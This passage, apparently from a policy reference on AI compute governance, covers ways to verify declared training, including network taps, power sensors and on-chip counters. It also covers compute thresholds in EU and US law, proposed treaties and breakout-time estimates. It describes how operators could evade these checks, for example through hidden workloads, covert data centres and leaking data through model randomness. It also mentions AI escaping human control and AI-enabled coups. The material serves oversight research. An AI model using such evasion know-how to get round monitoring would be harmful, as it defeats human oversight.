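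A successful re-run is evidence that the declared work produces the claimed result, but it does not show that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator might be able to fake a convincing record of training that never took place, and that inspectors would need further tests to detect this.

Rounding is the main source of error. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and different chips or software may use different orders. The inspector therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheater could exploit. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that a finished model can give answers identical to the last bit if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are all the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that achieves this in a leading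 model, reportedly with little loss of speed. Operators would have to log all these settings for an inspector to reproduce the answers.

The method also needs a place to do the re-running. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard, and they list building them among the remaining tasks. The inspector would supply and secure the chips, while the operator would control what information leaves the building.

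### Limiting and recording network traffic

Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than serving customers does. Limiting the data rate between small groups of chips could therefore make it hard for the groups to train one model together, while still allowing them to serve customers.

A group of 500 chips serving customers needs roughly 1.6 gigabits per second, if, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, a busy chip produces up to 2,000 tokens a second and each token travels in a packet of about 200 bytes. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. In a normal large training run, chips exchange updates every few seconds. If the limit kept each group of 500 H100s from working with the others, the largest run in 90 days would be 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same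 as in the accounting example.

Developers can weaken this method by changing how they train. Small-scale training over the public internet has shown that groups need much less bandwidth if they exchange updates less often or compress them. The limit would have to become stricter as these techniques improved, and would eventually interfere with serving customers. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or delay. Network equipment can enforce such a limit, but inspectors also need to know that the groups have no other connection.

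A network tap copies or records traffic without limiting it. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It computes hashes of all the data that pass through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change. The inspector keeps only the hashes. Later the inspector picks some at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared work generates them. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a chip that the other supplied.

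The taps would show whether the data leaving a site came from declared work. An operator could still run a hidden workload at the site, but would have trouble getting the results out. The largest remaining gap is the randomness in AI models' answers, which an operator could use to carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of the gap.

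The device has not yet been shown to work at full speed. A software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

Taps also fail if much of the traffic can go around them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the materials needed to block other routes would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price, but this estimate comes from three weeks of desk research and has not been physically tested. Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the work inside a site, but according to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to make room for them.

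### Power sensors

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it serves customers. Sensors outside the chip can detect the difference without relying on the operator's software. In 2026, researchers tested how well this works when the operator tries to hide the training.

Gargiulo and Kulp trained a program on examples of different workloads, and it recognised training from a chip's current with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with measurements from the chip itself. But when the researchers disguised the training in ways the programs had not seen before, detection fell to 43% in one case and to between 48% and 88% in another. (An additional test by Gargiulo and Kulp brought their figure back to at least 98%.)

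Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 while it did permitted work, then had a program flag anything that looked different. The program needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between training and serving, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

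If that rate held, 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, but a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden run would set off many sensors at once. The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of the recording, the program raised alarms almost constantly, which an inspector would notice, but when he mixed in a small amount of training, the program could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip does while they make the recording. Kimpson also used only one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

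Measuring how much work a chip did is harder than recognising the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could miss. A meter measures total energy, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed. An inspector has to accept any total that honest work could explain, so

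hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

On an Nvidia A100, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the cheapest 8-bit operations took 0.51. The uncertainty in idle energy could cover hidden work equal to 26% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. If the declared work uses 42% of that capacity, the bound is

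0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16.

The meter therefore cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. This worst case may be impossible to reach in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity in a test without raising total energy use above what honest work could use. An ordinary training run at 40% utilisation performs about as many operations, although the hidden work in the test was simple 8-bit arithmetic.

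The bound becomes tighter if the inspector knows more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the inspector can rely on | Hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| A power meter and a check on the declared number format | 116% |
| Re-running the declared work, with the clock speed known | 34% |
| Hidden work that needs as much energy per operation as the AI model tested | 7.1% |
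| A chip that stays loaded throughout, so its idle power is better known | 5.9% |

The second row already requires inspectors to read the clock speed without trusting the chip, which they cannot yet do. If they don't know the clock speed, re-running the work hardly helps, and the bound stays near 100%. Even the last row gives a looser bound than the accounting example, where the unexplained 5% of chip-hours, at 40% utilisation, came to 2% of the site's peak capacity. That is about a third of what power metering could miss in the last row.

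All these figures come from one model of chip, and the researchers read its built-in energy counter instead of an outside meter. Extending the bound to a whole site, where an operator can spread work over thousands of chips, is still an open problem. For now, power sensors look more useful for detecting training than for counting its operations.

### Security features on the chip

The most direct way to count operations is to have the chip count them. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an operator may be able to interfere with them. A reliable count needs protection against tampering, such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could sign a record of every workload, and an inspector could check the signatures. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually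 have the smallest margin of error of any method.

The extra circuits need not take up much space. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works and would stop the chip when the allowance ran out.

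Time is a larger obstacle. Ansari lists on-chip metering as needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for the new chips to become widespread. If development started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

Security flaws are the main source of error. Even an exact counter is useless if the operator can change it. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for preventing this kind of tampering. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival states would also have to trust the companies that design and make the chips.

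Companies have begun to use related features for other purposes. In a pilot project, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. They used Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run a program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. They were testing whether an outsider can examine a model without seeing its contents, which is a different problem from counting a chip's operations.

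### Six layers, secrecy and power

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers:

- security features on the chip
- network taps
- power and other sensors, combined with re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Each layer is meant to cover all four checks, so that if one layer fails, the others still work. The layers also protect one another, because an operator who tampers with chips or sensors needs technicians to do it, and any of them might reveal it.

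This framework is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and much of the technology it describes did not exist when the report appeared. Baker and colleagues conclude that operators will probably be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 sensor experiments are a start, but they cover only single chips. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of devices and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware methods more broadly. Even at the top of that range, the two sums together equal about what OpenAI spent on cloud computing every eight hours in 2025. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on billing records, inspections and people.

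Stronger verification also creates risks for the operator. To re-run part of a training run, an inspector needs the model, the data and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A jointly guarded cluster could limit leaks by releasing only a pass or fail result. A sensor or tap might contain hidden spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides examine, with randomly chosen devices taken apart for inspection.

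Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power. Whoever receives the reports learns what every major developer is doing. If chips needed a licence to keep running, whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival, so they suggest that several parties should have to approve any such step. They advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews, since governments could abuse them.

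Another safeguard is to monitor only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips working for several months. This would leave universities and small companies alone, but it would exempt a run on 500 chips like the one in the accounting example. As better algorithms let such runs produce more capable models, inspectors will have to choose between missing these runs and monitoring many more people.

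## Laws and proposed agreements that rely on compute limits

A law based on compute can measure the compute used to train one model, the capacity of one cluster of chips, the size of the company that develops the model, or a country's access to chips. None of the rules below that were in force in December 2026 limits the total compute one company can control. A developer that crosses a threshold has to report and publish more, but it can still train a model of any size on as many chips as it can afford.

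| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model's training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, security measures, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and the developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million a year | Incident reports within 15 days, public safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
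| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute and the developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million a year | Incident reports within 72 hours, public safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | A cluster's capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | Report to the federal government | Ended in January 2025 |
| US export controls | A chip's speed and destination | Differs by type of chip | The seller needs a licence | In force |

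These thresholds are low compared with the computing capacity of the largest developers' fleets. The next table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a rent of $1.60 per chip-hour. That price comes from long contracts, and a short-term customer might not get it.

| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent | Time on OpenAI's whole fleet of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a proposed ban) | 325 | $1.1 million | 24 minutes |
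| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 3,250 | $11 million | 4 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California, New York) | 32,500 | $112 million | 40 hours |

A bound on the largest actor's compute therefore does little to identify who might cross the EU's threshold. The 3 million H100e without a publicly named owner at the end of 2025 could have carried out about 900 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP at once. Regulators depend on developers to report themselves, and Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

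### How the EU counts training compute

The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is only an indication, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. Open-source models are not exempt from these extra duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

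For the higher threshold, developers have to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that adjusts the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
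| Training earlier models whose parameters become part of the new one | Training a "parent" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training helper models, such as those that grade the new model's answers |

These choices can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then uses a 200-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The developer keeps the best tenth of the data and trains the smaller model on it, which takes another 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. If the developer could count only the compute used to generate the data it kept, the total would be 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under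 the threshold.

Because the count for each model leaves out experiments, it misses most of a developer's research compute. Final training runs, for example, took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. The count also leaves out parent models, so a model can learn from one trained with 50 times the threshold compute and still stay below the threshold, as long as its own training and the generation of any private data use little enough compute.

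Developers may count operations from the hardware or from the model, using the two formulas at the start of this reference. They must count operations in every number format equally, so a developer training in 8 bits on H100s reaches the threshold in half the time it would take in 16 bits at the same utilisation.

### What happens near the threshold

A developer must estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain its method. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track compute during and after training, because later fine-tuning can bring the total above the threshold. The Commission's *Article 52* summary, based on the law as amended in July 2026, still gives the two-week deadline.

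The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so a reported figure of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could stand for a true value as high as 1.04 × 10²⁵. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. This uncertainty matters more for smaller companies, which have a reason to keep their training compute just below the threshold, than for the largest developers, since a model like Grok 4 is at about 50 times the threshold.

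A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should be exempt. It must show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not as capable as the most advanced models. It cannot use safeguards as an argument, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it finds the model equally capable or influential.

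According to Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the company can't be expected to know the original figure, and the model is one with systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company modifying a model the size of Grok 4 could therefore face a threshold about 50 times lower if the developer keeps its training compute secret.

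Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The amendments of July 2026 postponed parts of the Act on high-risk uses such as recruitment, but *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models already apply. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

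### State laws and the revenue test

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York's RAISE Act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or starts a run intending to use that many. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, even if the developer is headquartered elsewhere.

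All these developers have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. The Act also requires a developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year to register with the state, publish a safety framework and submit regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a violation can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

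California's SB 53 likewise requires developers to publish a safety framework only if their revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and, unlike the other two laws, requires independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

A revenue test spares small companies paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of the compute an actor controls. A start-up with no sales and no large affiliate could raise $112 million, rent 32,500 H100s for 90 days and train a model above 10²⁶ operations. In New York it would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. A company with large sales and a million chips falls outside the Act until it starts a run above the threshold. A regulator that wanted to know who *could* train such a model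 would have to ask about chips and rental contracts.

### Reporting large clusters

For 15 months, the United States required reports on large training runs and large clusters under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. A cluster counted if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

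This threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at the dense 16-bit rate, 51,000 at the dense 8-bit rate and 25,000 at the 8-bit rate with sparsity. A rule that sets a limit in operations per second should therefore specify the number format.

The order also applied its threshold to each cluster separately. An owner with ten sites of 90,000 H100s each, or 900,000 in all, would have been below the threshold at every site if it used the 16-bit rate. Requiring each owner to report its total would close this gap, and a regulator could compare the totals with sales figures.

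President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still showed governments can run a reporting system based on compute, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead. California's and New York's laws apply to models and their developers, and neither law brought back the requirement to report clusters.

### Export controls as an indirect limit

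American export controls come closest to limiting the compute of a whole country. Since October 2022, they have restricted sales to China of chips above set performance levels. They also cover the machines that make advanced chips, including those for EUV lithography.

The controls apply to each sale, so they slow the growth of China's stock but don't cap it. A buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. Nvidia's export-compliant H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit rate, so seven H20s slightly exceed one H100. Chinese companies had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If the Chinese state could pool them all, it could complete a run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, which is 60 times the threshold in the American state laws.

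The United States briefly planned to limit totals as well. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have capped the computing power that most countries could import, and would have barred large American cloud companies from placing more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of those countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Even this rule would have limited only where cloud companies put their chips, so they could have kept adding to their totals.

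According to Ansari, the controls also assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent chips. The controls themselves do not give officials these abilities.

American officials and legislators have proposed separate remedies:

- The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips.
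- The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the government control access to chips over the internet as it controls exports.
- A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department had not completed it when Executive Order 14110, which had called for it, came to an end.

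Chinese companies could still legally rent Nvidia chips abroad in 2026, as The Korea Times reported. The three measures would improve estimates of who controls which chips but would not limit how many chips one customer could use.

### A proposed ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a much stricter rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of every cluster above 16 H100e.

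They argue that an AI system far more capable than humans could escape human control and cause human extinction, and that the race to build one also raises the risk of misuse and war. The agreement would therefore stop development until researchers know how to continue safely, but people could keep using existing models. The parties would not trust each other, so the limits have to apply to something inspectors can check, such as chips, which are easier to track than ideas.

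The ban would rule out models that developers have already built. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the proposed limit.

The registration threshold leaves a margin below the ban. A cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, or two years with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. At the 16-bit rate, breaking the ban in 90 days with unregistered clusters would require linking about 20 of them. This is possible in principle, because developers have already completed runs of more than 10²³ FLOP over the internet.

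Keeping that margin would require many universities and small companies to register, because sixteen H100s fit in two standard servers and cost around $480,000 at $30,000 each. The much higher monitoring threshold that Baker and colleagues suggest would exempt such owners but miss the runs that Scher and colleagues want to stop. Which approach is better depends on how dangerous a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could be. Exempting universities would defeat the purpose if such a run could lead to superintelligence, but inspecting them would achieve little if the danger begins only at a much larger scale.

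The ban could also become obsolete, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would then have to decide which research is dangerous, and a ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large data centres. The research ban would also restrict scientists who have no plan to train a large model.

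Verification is difficult even for chips. Ansari points out that the main treaty proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. One proposal, by Ramiah and colleagues, would have chips stop automatically after a set number of operations. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will is missing. Uuk reported in November 2026 that Brussels was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, but that interest falls far short of a commitment to stop training.

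Even this agreement would not directly limit the size of an actor's fleet, because its compute limit applies to each training run. If a party withdrew, it could train on the chips it had been using to serve existing models, and OpenAI's fleet of late 2025 could exceed the limit in under half an hour. To give other countries time to respond, a treaty would also have to limit how many chips one party could bring together.

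### Why fixed thresholds age

A compute threshold that at first covers only the largest models will cover more models as chips become cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, which the first model passed in February 2025. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of runs. It then estimates how many models developers will release and how their sizes will be distributed below the largest.

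| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models released in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |

The range for 2027 is wide even though the forecast dates from May 2025. Spending in 2026 makes the conservative case unlikely, because that case assumes investment levels off after developers finish the clusters under construction at the time of the forecast. But heavy spending does not always produce large training runs. The median case assumes the largest run grows 4.6-fold every year, yet OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

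All the figures probably understate how many models a regulator would have to deal with. They cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones. When Epoch AI made the forecast, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were notable. The forecast also counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, while a law might require a separate report for each.

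A relative threshold would move with the largest models. For example, a law could cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. In the median case, it would cover 11 new notable models in 2030, few enough for a small agency to examine closely. By then, over 200 models would have passed the fixed threshold.

Relative thresholds require regulators to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. A company planning a model could not be sure whether the law would apply, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold before training finished. A model also does not become less dangerous when someone trains a bigger one. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to produce a model that helps people build weapons, the 200th such model deserves as much attention as the first.

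The EU combines the two approaches. The 10²⁵ threshold is fixed, but a developer can avoid the duties by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the European Commission expects that standard to rise over time. The drawback is that each developer above the threshold has to make its own case. The Commission can also change the threshold, though the Act has no formula for doing so. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

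A fixed compute threshold with a scheduled review seems the most workable choice for reporting duties. Developers know in advance whether a rule applies to them, and the agency can raise the threshold when reports about ordinary models begin to crowd out the important ones. The parties to a treaty banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP would instead have to keep lowering the limit, because better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same compute.

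## What a bound says about particular threats

A limit in FLOP is useful only if the runs it allows are reasonably safe and other countries would have time to respond to a larger run. To judge this, an analyst picks an actor, estimates how much compute it can control, works out how long it would need to complete a run of a given size, and asks what the resulting model could do.

The third step gives the breakout time, which is how long a given set of chips would need to complete a run of a given size. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for the time needed to carry out any prohibited AI activity, such as building a secret data centre or secretly making chips. It lists the length of that time as an open research question.

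### Breakout time for 10,000 chips

An actor with 10,000 H100e, about 0.05% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, can perform 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Dividing the size of a run by this daily total gives the breakout time, which is 29 days for 10²⁵ FLOP and 292 days for 10²⁶ FLOP.

Better algorithms shorten these times. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a year from now 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the same 10,000 chips could complete that run in 97 days.

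| Fleet | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Same capability as 10²⁶ FLOP, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 292 days | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 29 days | 292 days | 97 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 10 days |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 40 hours | 13 hours |

The times in this table start when the chips are connected and the actor has a tested training method. Gathering the chips, connecting them and running experiments could take a first-time developer longer than the training run.

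An actor with few chips may also finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms. Suppose these cut the compute needed threefold each year. A run that would take *T* years today then finishes *w* + *T* ÷ 3^*w* years from now if the actor waits *w* years to start it. This total is smallest when the actor waits until the run would take 1 ÷ ln 3 = 0.91 years, or 332 days. An actor whose run would already take less than that finishes soonest by starting at once. An actor with 1,000 H100e would need eight years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but if it waited two years before starting, it could have an equally capable model in just under three years overall.

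The last step is to compare the run with known models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4's. Testing existing models trained with similar compute on a dangerous task gives a first idea of what the actor could achieve, though newer methods would make the actor's model more capable. Baker and colleagues warn that confirming a run stayed below a limit does not establish that the limit addresses the danger, so someone has to investigate that separately.

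### A covert state project

A state that had agreed to stop large training runs might carry one out in secret. The 10,000 chips in the example could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months, and they draw only about 10 megawatts, so satellites might miss the site.

Hiding a larger site would be harder but might be possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a government might be able to power such a site without the public grid. A site of that size could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in only 29 days.

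The same work estimates that the computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If a state could keep replacing its chips with the newest ones, the breakout time at a 10-megawatt site would fall 4.8-fold a year (3 from better algorithms × 1.6 from better chips), from 292 days to 61 after one year and 13 after two. If it could get no new chips, only better algorithms would shorten the time, to 97 days and then 32.

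Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden sites will fail before any other part of an agreement. Small sites employ fewer people and look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors have many more buildings to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to examine one by one.

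Tracking new chips from the factory to an approved site does not fail in the same way, although stealing enough chips becomes easier when a violation needs fewer of them. If tracking works, inspectors only have to find chips that were already hidden when the agreement began, but there could still be many of these. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100e, would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days if the state could collect and connect them all.

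The absolute amount of compute matters if a single model above some level of capability would be dangerous wherever it was. Scher and colleagues follow this reasoning in the MIRI proposal, which is why they set its registration threshold as low as 16 H100e.

If the state wants to overtake a rival that has stopped training, its compute relative to the rival's matters more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) mathematically models such a breakout during a pause. In its main example, a follower six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the catch-up time, so deterring the stronger follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

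The cost of monitoring can determine whether two nearly equal parties can reach an agreement. In the model, they cannot at the baseline cost. Halving the cost lowers the catch-up time required for an agreement to 3.45 months, which is less than the stronger follower's 4.4 months, so an agreement becomes possible. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the direction of the result is plausible because a stronger rival leaves inspectors less time.

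### A developer that outgrows its rivals and overseers

The largest developers could already exceed every threshold in the table within days, so an absolute bound is little help in judging the danger they pose. Forethought, a research organisation, examined one such danger in its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. People who want to seize power normally need many others to cooperate, and some may refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could do the work instead, a few people in control of them would need much less help. The relative share of compute matters most for this danger, because rivals and governments with comparable AI systems could resist.

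In his forecast for AI 2027, Dean expected that a leading developer at the end of 2027 could use 6% of its compute to run about one million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the compute could run 100,000 copies on the same share. These numbers assume the scenario's very rapid progress, so they illustrate how the number of copies depends on compute but are not an independent forecast.

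An analyst can also convert a lead in compute into time:

**lead in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the rival's effective compute)**

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the rival's fleet stays the same size and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a twofold lead is worth 7.6 months. If its fleet also triples each year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year and the same lead is worth 3.8 months. A tenfold lead is worth 25 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. The calculation assumes both developers know the same methods, so the leader's advantage would be longer if it had secret ones.

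By this measure, no developer had a large lead in compute at the end of 2025. The central estimate for OpenAI's fleet was only 10% higher than the one for Google DeepMind's, well within the error of either. But a large rental deal or a merger could quickly raise a developer's share, and a law that applies to one model at a time would not reveal the change. A regulator would need to compare fleets and ask how much compute each company uses to run AI systems for its own purposes.

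Outside checks on this internal use are recent and depend on the companies' consent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. Each company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved its non-public information for the report. A developer that was pulling ahead, or planning to misuse its lead, could leave such an arrangement.

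### A small group that rents chips

A small group that wants to use AI for a cyberattack needs a model that is good enough for the task, not one that is better than everyone else's. The absolute amount of compute it can get therefore matters, and money usually limits that amount. At $1.60 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 625,000 H100-hours, or 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same budget would buy the equivalent of 2.7 × 10²⁴ of today's FLOP after one year and 8 × 10²⁴ after two, even if rental prices did not fall.

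The group could also use up its 625,000 H100-hours in under three days if it found a provider with 10,000 H100s available. An auditor who received customers' totals twice a year might learn of the run months later. To stop it, the provider would have to check the customer before renting out the chips or notice the run while it was under way.

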